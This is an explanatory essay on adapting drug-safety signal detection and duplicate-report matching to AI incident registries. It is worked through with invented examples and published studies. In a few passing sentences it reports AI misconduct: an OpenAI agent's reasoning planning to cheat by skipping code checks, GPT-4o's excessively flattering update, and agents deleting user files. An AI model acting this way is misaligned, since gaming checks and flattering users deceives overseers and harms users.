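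The simple IC is a special case with a single gamma curve and α = β = 0.5. The updated mean is then (N + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5), the expression inside the IC's logarithm. Tan and colleagues use this curve for a more extreme example, in which the ratio for one report against 0.01 expected falls from 100 to 2.94.

Analysts usually report the empirical Bayes estimate as a geometric mean, the EBGM, and flag a pair if the lower end of its 90% interval is at least 2. This is stricter than the test for the IC, whose lower bound only has to exceed a ratio of 1. Two gamma curves may also be too few. Tan and colleagues point out that many pairs in drug databases can't occur, such as a tablet and an injection-site reaction, and that the method doesn't allow for the extra zeros they produce. AI registries would also have impossible pairs, such as a face recognition camera and harm from medical advice.

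### A hundred thousand pairs

System A and data deletion are one pair. A registry with 500 systems and 200 harm codes has 100,000 pairs, and an analyst who tests them all will find some high ratios by luck. With only 10,000 reports, most pairs are empty and can't be flagged for having too many reports. The number of false flags would therefore be much lower than the textbook figure of 2,500, which assumes a 2.5% chance of error in each of 100,000 tests.

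If reports were spread evenly and no system had a link to any harm, about 15 pairs would reach three reports by chance, each with a PRR above 30. But real reports cluster. Suppose 20 popular systems attract half of all reports and 25 common harms make up half, still with no link between any system and any harm. The rule of Evans and colleagues would then flag roughly 160 pairs. Most of these combine a popular system with a rare harm, where 0.7 reports are expected and three are enough for a flag. Staff would need three weeks to read the roughly 600 reports behind these false flags. The IC rule would produce about 45 false flags, whose reports would take about a week to read.

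System A's pair would remain significant after any realistic correction for the number of tests. If reports are independent and ten are expected, the chance of receiving 40 or more is below one in a trillion.

Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) warn in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* that shrinkage reduces false flags without guaranteeing any particular limit. They mention a 99% interval as one simple way to be stricter. Tan and colleagues also review a method that uses simulation. A computer randomly assigns system A's 500 reports to the 200 harms, in proportion to how common each harm is in the registry. It records the most extreme result for any harm and repeats this thousands of times. A harm is flagged only if its real result is more extreme than 95% of those recorded by chance. This limits the chance of any false flag to 5% per system, so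 among 500 systems with no link to any harm, about 25 would still have at least one false flag. Some versions of the test cover a whole group of products at once.

All of these corrections reduce sensitivity. Huang and Chakraborty simulated databases with many weak links among rare reactions and new drugs, and found that existing methods miss many of them once analysts limit false discoveries. Their own model shares information across related drugs, and it often detected at least twice as many. Among six statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), they found that the patterns of reported reactions correlate at 0.40 to 0.68, so one statin's record is partial evidence about another's. Like a new drug, a new version of a chatbot has few reports of its own, but its predecessor may have hundreds.

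### How many flags turn out to be real?

Evans and colleagues applied their rule to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK from 1996 to 1998. The rule produced 481 flags. On closer examination, 70% were known side effects and 13% probably came from the illness under treatment. The remaining 17%, about 82 flags, needed further evaluation.

So at least 70% of the flags pointed to real side effects, which is good for a calculation that takes seconds. But the test favours the method, because doctors who have read about a side effect are more likely to recognise and report it. A method can therefore score well by flagging side effects that doctors already believe in. Checking the flags also doesn't show how many side effects the method missed.

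A fairer test would use only the reports that arrived before regulators recognised the side effect, which requires a list of known side effects and the dates they were recognised. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Kefala and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to extract side effects from 17,763 successive versions of official EU product information, which produced 110,823 pairs of drug and side effect for 1,479 medicines. Only about a quarter of the side effects were identified after the drug went on sale, and only these can be used to test whether a method gives early warning. Kefala and colleagues have published the list but not yet a ranking of methods, though they say that current methods produce a substantial proportion of false alerts.

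An earlier study tested several methods on the databases of national agencies, international organisations and drug companies. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, report that it found no method was best everywhere, that greater sensitivity often meant more false flags, and that precision declined as a drug got older and its reports more varied. A registry therefore can't simply adopt a success rate measured on another database. AI products differ from one another much more than drugs do, so an AI registry should probably trust such figures even less.

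EMA validated fewer than 3% of the potential signals that its team reviewed in detail in 2025, which gives a rough idea of the yield in practice. This figure isn't comparable with the 70% above, because EMA looks for new problems, so a flag for a known side effect is correct but of little use to it.

The few successes still matter. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, estimates that perhaps 60 to 70% of the changes to drug labels after approval originate in databases like FAERS. He also cites the diabetes drug pioglitazone, whose label changed after a disproportionality analysis suggested a link with bladder cancer and further studies supported it.

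### What a high ratio leaves open

The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 4.75 doesn't mean that system A is 4.75 times as likely to delete someone's data. The table would look the same whether the system had ten thousand users or ten million. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If system A's users sent another 500 reports about its clumsy prose, deletions would fall from 8% to 4% of its reports and the PRR would halve to 2.4, even though the system deleted as much data as before. For the same reason, a system that people otherwise like can have a very high ratio for its one fault. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a few studies in which the ratios for known side effects correlate only weakly with measured risks.

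A high ratio also doesn't show what caused the harm. Fusaroli and colleagues demonstrate this with reports from VigiBase, which contains 167 reports of stroke with insulin, against 114 expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, there are fewer reports of stroke with insulin than expected, 81 against 166.

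The same could happen to system A, which is an agent with permission to change files. Most of the other 9,500 reports may concern chatbots and cameras that cannot delete a user's data. Suppose 900 of them concern other agents with access to files, and 150 of the 160 other deletion reports come from this group. Deletions make up 8% of the reports about system A and 16.7% of those about the other agents. Among agents, the PRR is 0.48, and system A has 40 deletion reports where 68 would be expected.

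The right comparison depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to let any agent touch their files should care about the first result, and someone choosing between agents should care about the second. The choice of comparison also mattered for SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. Hammad and colleagues recount that early analyses linked them to acute kidney injury, that the signal disappeared when researchers compared them with suitable alternative drugs, and that later studies suggested they may even protect the kidneys.

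Extremely high ratios can result from coding errors. VigiBase has 1,707 reports that combine lanadelumab with hereditary angioedema, when only 0.6 would be expected. Lanadelumab treats that disease, and many reports probably list the patient's illness as a side effect. An AI tool that detects forged videos could get an alarmingly high ratio for forged videos in the same way.

A low ratio doesn't show that a product is safe either. Finasteride is taken mostly by men, and the whole database has 59 reports of breast cancer with the drug, only slightly more than the 47 expected. Among men alone, there are 47 reports where 1 was expected. The overall comparison hides this difference because it includes so many women, whose risk of breast cancer is much higher. Whether finasteride causes the cancers remains disputed, but nobody would have noticed the pattern without splitting the data by sex.

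A registry can miss a real signal if it analyses only its most serious reports, as it might when short of staff. VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with the cancer drug pembrolizumab, against 152 expected, and the drug's effect on the heart is well established. Among serious reports alone, there are 261 against 291 expected, so the combination is no longer flagged. Cancer patients are frail, so even their milder side effects tend to appear in reports marked serious. For other drugs, the restriction removes most of the milder reports, so heart failure makes up a larger share of those that remain and the expected count rises.

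A few well-documented reports can sometimes reveal a signal that a ratio misses. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has 31 reports of sensitivity to light, fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports in eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. Four patients recovered after they stopped taking it, and the reaction returned in two of them when they restarted it. A user who shows that an AI agent deletes the same folder each time it gets the same instruction provides similar evidence, but statistics based on counts give that report no more weight than a vague complaint.

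### Open data and easy statistics

Anyone can download FAERS from the FDA and compute a PRR in a spreadsheet. Retraction Watch reports that researchers published about 100 studies mining FAERS for signals in 2021, 600 in 2024, and more than 600 in 2025 by mid-September. One journal, *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, published 174 in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers for the year, even though it was rejecting more than 80% of such submissions. In July 2025 it stopped considering uninvited ones. *Frontiers in Pharmacology* now requires independent validation with other data. It has rejected 739 FAERS papers since July 2024, and it published nine between updating its author guidelines in 2025 and September of that year.

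Many of the papers have no research question, according to Khouri. One presented pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe for pulmonary hypertension. *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (Khouri and colleagues, 2025) partly blames user-friendly public dashboards and notes that many of the papers are hard to tell apart from the output of paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced articles. The problem extends beyond drug safety. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes an explosion of papers based on open health data and points to evidence that formulaic, AI-assisted work is partly responsible. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), Spick and colleagues examined 36 datasets and compared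 the number of publications with a forecast from the trend before 2023.

Journals can't easily retract these papers, because the data are real and the calculations are usually correct. Khouri calls them useless but "not fake", then adds "Probably." Patients may still stop taking a medicine because of a published warning, and other researchers may spend money checking a chance result.

The papers commonly use several measures at once. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, from June 2026, accepts a signal only if the ROR, the PRR, the IC and the empirical Bayes method all detect it. This removes some flags based on small counts, but all four measures are calculated from the same two-by-two table, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If the 40 reports about system A came from one angry competitor, every measure would still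 flag the pair.

The READUS-PV guideline sets out what a published analysis should disclose. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues developed it with a panel of 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators (*The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, 2024). They reduced 97 suggestions from an open survey to 32 recommendations under 14 headings, through two rounds of voting and a final meeting. Authors should, for example, give the date they extracted the data, justify every exclusion, name the thresholds they used, present all results with their intervals, and make clear that the method alone can't prove cause or measure how often a harm occurs. Earlier reviews had found that over 75% of published studies left out essential details and that more than two thirds of authors overstated or misread their results.

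Better disclosure won't make a pointless study useful. Hammad and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, welcome READUS-PV but note that nobody has shown it reduces false alarms. They want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which findings should be published before they are validated. Their concern about needless alarm is fair, but a drug company has an interest in keeping unconfirmed signals about its products unpublished.

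AI incident data are also open, and the same formulas can be applied to them. Outsiders who compute a ratio from the AI Incident Database have one advantage over FAERS users, because they can also read the news articles behind it. FAERS users can download the coded fields but not the written accounts of what happened, which Cutroneo and colleagues say may take a freedom-of-information request to obtain.

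## Is AI incident data ready for these statistics?

The table for system A assumed that every report named a system, every harm had a fixed code, and most cells held enough reports to compare. Drug agencies can usually rely on all three. In AI incident data, the system is often unknown, coders disagree about the harm, and nearly all the cells would be empty.

### Which product was it?

According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents. A patient can read a drug's name on the packet, but a mother who gets a call in her daughter's cloned voice doesn't know which program made it. Such cases are common, since the language model behind the tracker classifies about half of all reported incidents as intentional, and the victim of a deliberate act has often never used the system involved. Scams and fraud were the largest group in the summer batch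 that Atherton described, with 27 of the 148 entries, and hardly any of their titles name the tool that made the fake.

The AI Incident Database fills such gaps with placeholders. It lists Incident 1315, about fake nude images of pupils at a Louisiana middle school, under both "unknown image generator developers" and "unknown deepfake technology developers". A program that counted names would count two products here and treat every unidentified image generator in the database as the same one.

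Even a correct AI system name tells an analyst less than a drug name does, because a drug normally keeps its formula for years. When a drug's formula does change, its name can mislead. A new version of Levothyrox, a thyroid medicine, went on sale in France in March 2017, and by July the media were reporting a rise in side effects. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) counted 8 uses of the phrase "side effects" in one section of a French health forum in 2016, 183 in 2017 and 14 in 2019. Pooling those years under one brand name would have obscured the change.

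AI products often change like this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and made it excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that this resulted from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after someone had changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The product name that users saw stayed the same in both cases.

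To pin down what a user was dealing with, an identifier would have to cover:

- the model and its exact version
- the system prompt
- the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the user, the model and other programs
- the tools the system could use, and its permissions
- the deployer, meaning the company that built the product around the model
- whatever the user had added, such as custom instructions or connected accounts

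Few users could report more than the product's name and the time of the incident. A developer with good records could use those to look up most of the other details. But Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that customers can modify a system or connect it to others, and that logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. They expect some information to be missing even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

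### Lumping and splitting versions

Suppose the registry does record the versions. System C released five of them during the ten weeks, and each received 100 reports. Deletions of user data make up 2% of all reports in the registry, so each version would be expected to have about two deletions. Version 4 has eight because of a bad update, and the other four versions have two each. Four companies deploy version 4 with their own prompts and tools, and each company accounts for 25 of the version's reports, including two deletions.

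| What the analyst counts as the product | Reports | Deletions | Expected | Lower bound of the IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C, all versions | 500 | 16 | 10 | −0.19 |
| Version 4 | 100 | 8 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Version 4 at one deployer | 25 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.27 |

Only the middle row produces a flag, because its lower bound is above zero. Lumping the versions together dilutes the bad update's reports with 400 ordinary ones. Splitting by deployer leaves two reports in each cell, too few to distinguish from chance. But if one deployer's prompt had caused all eight deletions, splitting by deployer would have been the right choice.

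An analyst can't know in advance which level matters, so it makes sense to record the finest detail available and group it afterwards, since nobody can split reports by a version that the registry never recorded. Testing several levels produces more false flags, and a ten-week window may be too slow if the developer replaces a bad version within days. Borrowing information from earlier versions, as Huang and Chakraborty's model does across statins, helps only if successive versions behave alike, and a bad update behaves differently from the version before it.

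### A vocabulary of harms

Instead of a single dictionary like MedDRA, AI registries have several competing schemes, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, divide into those that classify causes and those that classify harms:

| Scheme | What it classifies | How it divides incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Harm | Tangible or intangible, actual or possible, then by type, such as injury, financial loss or violation of rights |
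| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | Cause | The system's goal, its technology and the technical failure, each marked "known" or "potential" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it arose |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Harm | 7 domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and 24 subdomains |

It is reasonable to have several schemes, because people who want to prevent a failure need different categories from people who want to compensate its victims. For disproportionality analysis, though, coders have to apply at least one scheme to every report. When the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with labels from CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University) and 188 with GMF labels. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found that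 none of the schemes hosted there yet covered the whole database. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to label incidents, comes closest to full coverage.

The categories also overlap. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, tested a list of 20 risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. A deepfake video with false political claims fits three of them because it is misinformation, a use of AI as a weapon, and an attack through video. Overlap does little damage in drug reports, which can list several reactions. If an AI scheme allows only one label per incident, the coder adds the video to the category they prefer and leaves it out of the other two counts.

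Long lists of codes cause problems too. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving children and never used 14 of their codes for harm to an individual. One of the unused codes was "anxiety / distress", probably because the list also contained "emotional distress". They applied the code for sexualisation to 316 incidents. Registries also have to update their lists as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that each revision makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

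### Do coders agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 80% of incidents and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For ordered ratings such as severity, a weighted version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

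MIT's June 2026 pilot study compared eight models against human labels for ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of its seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports. They followed the same instructions as the models and had to ignore anything else they knew about the cases. They rated the incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on the final labels.

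Before that discussion, the reviewers' weighted kappa was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. By the usual conventions, those are "fair" and "moderate". The models did about as well as the humans on most of the schemes:

| Scheme | Ratings | Models compared with the human level, before any change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of ten types of harm | 100 | Several above it, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
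| Causal taxonomy | 30 | All eight comfortably above it |
| Domain | 10 | Most close to it, Gemini 3 Flash clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some short of it, by about one incident |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Far below it for many models, with four of the eight worse than chance |

To fix the EU AI Act ratings, MIT asked one of the models, Opus 4.6, to read the reasoning behind the models' ratings and suggest clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested its five suggestions separately and then together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer across repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

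Ten incidents can't establish much, because a model that gets the domain right for seven of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. MIT also used the same ten incidents to improve the prompt and to judge the result, though it plans to hold back some human-reviewed cases for later checks. The comparison with humans probably favors the models too, because the models are scored against labels that two people had discussed, while the human level is how well those two people agreed before talking. Experts often disagree about severity, so a model could match the human level there and still often disagree with the agreed labels.

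Other studies also find that models code incidents about as consistently as people, at least on narrow questions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked whether incidents fitted a precise description, such as an injury involving an autonomous vehicle. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) identified which work tasks were involved in an incident, and *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) identified who did what to repair the damage.

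| Study and task | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues, autonomous vehicles | κ 0.56 | κ 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, AI chatbots | κ 0.68 | κ 0.81 |
| *The Quiet Path*, 100 workplace incidents | κ 0.89 | κ 0.97 |
| *What Comes After Harm?*, repairs in 200 incidents | 93% | 87% |
| *What Comes After Harm?*, people and groups involved | 90% | 79% |

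Overall agreement can be high even when agreement on one component is low. The small model that Mengesha and colleagues used reached only 0.51 agreement with people on whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of harm, while people reached 0.80 with one another. The 0.97 in *The Quiet Path* was also measured on the same 100 incidents used to refine the prompt.

Accuracy also differs sharply between categories. Lambros and Wilson had three language models vote on each incident's category, then checked a sample by hand. The label for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a system) was correct 93% of the time, while the label for weaknesses in vector databases, which some AI systems use to look up text, was correct 13% of the time.

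A registry can calculate how such errors affect a signal. System A had four times as many deletion reports as expected. Suppose only 13% of the reports coded as deletions are correct, and the wrongly coded ones are spread across systems like reports in general. The measured ratio is then 0.13 × 4 + 0.87 × 1 = 1.4, and the signal is almost gone. At 93% accuracy, the ratio would be 3.8. Errors that depend on the product are worse because they can create a false signal. For example, a model that associates agents with file deletion might code "my work has vanished" as a deletion if the report is about an agent, but as a display fault if it is about a chatbot.

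The reports themselves are part of the difficulty. Jiao and colleagues coded mostly from public accounts, and their human coders reached 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for causes on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for which 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Coders of internal records agree more. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports kappas of 0.89 to 0.93 for symptoms, causes and fixes, after several rounds of practice. Engineers who sorted 156 failures into four causes for *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reached 0.89. Both studies sorted technical faults into few categories, so better records probably explain only part of the higher agreement.

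### How many incidents are there per cell?

By mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828. Suppose it holds 1,800 incidents involving 200 systems. With MIT's 24 subdomains as harm codes, the table has 4,800 cells, with an average of 0.375 incidents per cell. If the incidents were spread randomly across the cells, about 69% of the cells would be empty and fewer than 1% would contain three or more incidents. Excluding incidents with no known developer would roughly halve the average.

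The IC flags a cell with 0.375 expected incidents only once it has four actual ones, more than ten times the expected number. To detect a doubling, the registry would need about seven expected incidents in the cell, and therefore nearly 19 times as much data. The OECD's monitor has 19,565 entries and would average about four per cell, enough for the IC to flag a pair with ten entries. But many of those entries are only hazards, and a larger collection doesn't identify the missing products.

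The incidents also vary greatly in scale. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Incident 1825 is an autonomous bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. Each adds one to its cell. Drug reports are more uniform, since each normally describes one patient. Counting victims instead of incidents would let a few large incidents dominate the total. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 12 incidents from 2025 involved a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations about suicide or self-harm. Six of the 12 were individual cases, so nearly all of that total must come from a few of the others.

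News-based registries can get enough incidents in each cell only by using broad groups. Ten types of system and MIT's seven domains make 70 cells, with an average of 26 incidents each. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) works at about this level, with autonomous vehicles and deepfake fraud as its cases, and treats the counts as a noisy signal instead of a measure of harm. But broad groups produce findings of little interest. A high ratio for deepfake tools and fraud would be unsurprising, and a high ratio for deepfakes and elections might only reflect Atherton's search through the Kosovan press. Registries could also borrow information from similar harms, as *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) proposes for drug reactions.

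### Where might fuller data come from?

Vulnerability registries already have enough reports for these statistics. They supplied 6,297 of the 6,639 labelled incidents that Lambros and Wilson studied. Of all 6,639, 2,394 fitted none of the 20 categories, but the remaining 4,245 still average over 200 per category. Vulnerability records also tend to name the product and the affected versions. But they count flaws that someone found, so a high ratio may show where researchers have been looking.

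US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this requirement produced 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But Waymo accounts for 68% of the crash reports. Even if every crash of a given type were Waymo's, its count would be only about 1.5 times the expected number (1 ÷ 0.68). Comparing Waymo with other companies would therefore reveal little, and comparing Waymo's software versions with one another would be more useful.

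Medical device data come closest to drug data. Regulators share a list of codes for device problems, and *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* (Kelly, Stanford and colleagues, 2026) applied disproportionality analysis to pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. Data on AI devices are still sparse. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 devices to 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, and the vast majority concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose app. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers 903 devices, and the most common problem code applied to only 12 of the recalled devices.

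There appears to be no published disproportionality study of an AI product, medical or otherwise. The closest work may be *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which sets out a framework for identifying systemic harms from individual reports.

The best source is probably the complaint logs of the companies that run these systems. A large chatbot provider knows the version and time for each complaint and could fill the cells quickly. Complaints also catch problems that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a company that compares only its own versions will miss a fault they all share, since it will be equally common in every row. Finding such a fault requires data from competitors, and companies have good reason not to pool their logs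 because of liability.

### What AI systems have that drugs lack

Drug investigators often have to rely on a patient's memory of what they took and when. An AI system can record the exact time, the user's input, the output and every action. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these activity logs for investigators, along with system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. For some agents, the logs also include the agent's written reasoning. In one test, an OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

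Exact times make a bad update easier to spot. Patients start a drug on different days and react at different speeds, but a software update can reach all users within hours. If complaints about deletions jump on the afternoon of a release, the timing is strong evidence even when the ratio for the whole ten weeks looks normal. A company that releases an update gradually also has a comparison group, the users who haven't received it yet.

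Investigators' greatest advantage is that they can repeat the event. Doctors can't ethically restart a drug a hundred times to see whether a reaction returns, but an investigator can give an AI agent the same instruction 100 times in a sealed copy of the user's folder. If the new version deletes the folder in eight runs and the old version in none, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the two versions were equally likely to delete it. A single well-documented report can therefore lead to an experiment that tests the cause.

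Replay works only if the developer still has the version involved and lets outsiders use it. The investigator also has to restore the system prompt, the tools and any web pages the agent read, which may have changed since. A conversation that developed over months is much harder to repeat than a single command, and the logs needed to repeat it contain details of the user's private life. Replay is therefore most promising for agents that delete files and least promising for companion chatbots, where some of the most serious alleged harms have occurred.

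## How are duplicate reports recognised?

The 40 reports of deleted data gave system A a PRR of 4.75. Suppose those reports describe only eight incidents, each reported five times. Merging the duplicates leaves system A with 8 deletions among 468 reports, and its PRR falls to (8 ÷ 468) ÷ (160 ÷ 9,500), or about 1.0. Deletions are then about as common among system A's reports as among other systems' reports.

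Merging only the suspicious reports can also mislead. If the 160 deletion reports about other systems are really 32 incidents, also reported five times each, merging those too brings the PRR back up to 5.0, and an analyst who checked for duplicates only where there was a flag would dismiss a real signal. The registry therefore has to check all 10,000 reports for duplicates, and since its staff can read only 2,000 in that time, a program has to do most of the checking.

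### Why reports of one incident disagree

Duplicate reports are rarely identical. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports that FDA staff had gathered for 12 safety reviews. Reviewers read the reports, including the written accounts, and judged that 901 (39%) belonged to 237 sets of duplicates. The largest set contained 21 reports of one case. All the reports in a set gave the same country in 97% of sets and the same sex in 94%, but the same coded reactions in only 29%. All seven fields that the study compared matched in only 16% of sets. A program that required an exact match on those fields would have missed at least some of the duplicates in the other 84%.

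Reports of the chatbot's advice about heart medicine could easily differ in these ways. The son might describe the harm as bad medical advice, his sister might describe it as a missed treatment, and the local paper might give only the date of publication. A matching method has to allow for some disagreement between reports without treating every pair of complaints about a chatbot as duplicates.

### Scoring a pair of reports

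The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard theory, called probabilistic record linkage, in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field: *m*, the chance that the field agrees if two reports describe the same incident, and *u*, the chance that it agrees if they describe different incidents. A field that agrees adds log₂(m ÷ u) to the pair's score, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u)), which is normally negative.

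Take two reports that name the same version of a system, the same date and the same type of harm, but different countries:

| Field | Result | m | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 |
| Date | agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 |
| Type of harm | agrees | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.2 |
| Country | disagrees | 0.90 | 0.30 | −2.8 |
| Total, before rounding | | | | +12.4 |

A score of 12.4 means that this pattern is 2 to the power of 12.4, or about 5,500, times as likely for two reports of one incident as for two unrelated reports. Because almost all pairs of reports are unrelated, a high score can still leave a duplicate unlikely. If one pair in 10,000 is a duplicate, the odds are 5,500 to 10,000, a probability of only about 35%. If the countries had also matched, the score would have been 16.8 and the probability 92%.

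These values of *m* and *u* are invented. A real registry estimates *m* from duplicates that people have confirmed and *u* from how often each value occurs in its reports, so agreement on a rare value counts for more. Two reports gain 2.2 points if both name a chatbot that appears in 20% of all reports, and 9.9 points if both name a system that appears in 0.1%. An empty field can add zero points.

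Adding up the scores assumes that the fields are independent, and often they aren't. For example, only a system with access to files can delete a user's data, so two reports that involve the same coding agent are more likely to involve the same harm too. Adding both scores then counts some of the evidence twice.

### Fifty million pairs

The registry's 10,000 reports can be paired in about 50 million ways (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). If a quarter of the reports come in groups of five duplicates, there are 500 groups with ten pairs each, or 5,000 duplicate pairs. That is about one pair in 10,000, the figure used above.

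A flood makes this worse. If the number of reports grows tenfold, with the same share of duplicates in groups of the same size, duplicate pairs also grow tenfold but total pairs grow a hundredfold. The score of 12.4 would then mean a probability of about 5%, not 35%. In a very large database, very few pairs are duplicates. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new matching program found 54 confirmed duplicates among 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports from VigiBase, the global database.

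Programs reduce the number of comparisons by blocking, which means comparing only reports that already have something in common. The VigiBase program compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and have reactions in the same broad class, such as heart disorders. If the fictitious registry compares only reports about the same system, and 20 popular systems account for half of its reports, about 650,000 pairs remain, or 1.3% of the total. However, the program would then never compare two reports of the same incident that name different systems, and such reports may be common when victims don't know which tool harmed them.

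Simple scoring hardly needs blocking at this size. The VigiBase program compares about a billion pairs per second on one large rented machine, so 50 million pairs would take a fraction of a second. Blocking matters more if a language model or a person has to read both reports in each pair. At one minute per pair, a person would need about 95 years of nonstop reading to compare all 50 million.

### How well do the drug agencies' programs work?

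Precision and recall measure how well a program detects duplicate reports. Precision is the share of marked pairs that are real duplicates, and recall is the share of real duplicates that the program marks.

VigiBase has used a program called vigiMatch for over a decade. The older version, which Barrett and colleagues call vigiMatch2017, adds up scores much as in the example and corrects for drugs and reactions that often occur together. In an earlier European evaluation, it found duplicates that the simpler rules of national agencies had missed. Staff at some agencies had also dismissed real duplicates because their software gave them so many false matches to check.

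The new version learns from about 1,100 pairs of reports that people have labelled, along with millions of random pairs that are almost certainly unrelated. It uses a support vector machine, which finds the weights that best separate duplicates from other pairs. It also extracts dates from the written accounts and counts dates a few days apart as a partial match. To measure precision, Barrett and colleagues gave each program random pairs until it had marked 100 as duplicates, which a doctor then checked. To measure recall, they used lists of known duplicates, mostly from the American, British, Dutch and Spanish authorities.

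The FDA has its own program, which also takes clinical details from the written accounts. Kreimeyer, Dang and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Confidence in Deduplication of Drug Safety Reports with Natural Language Processing*, let safety reviewers use the program in their normal work for six months and compared its results with the reviewers' on 26 collections of reports.

| Program | Precision | Recall |
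|---|---|---|
| vigiMatch2017, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New vigiMatch, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New vigiMatch, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |
| FDA program, average over 26 collections | 67% | 71% |

The FDA's figures don't show that its program is better than vigiMatch. FDA reviewers had already gathered reports about one drug and one problem, so duplicates were much more common among the pairs than in VigiBase as a whole. The program's results also varied widely, from nearly perfect on two collections to significantly less precise on those with more than 800 reports. The increase in vigiMatch's precision for drugs, from 41 to 54 in 100, could be due to chance, but its new version had higher recall on every list.

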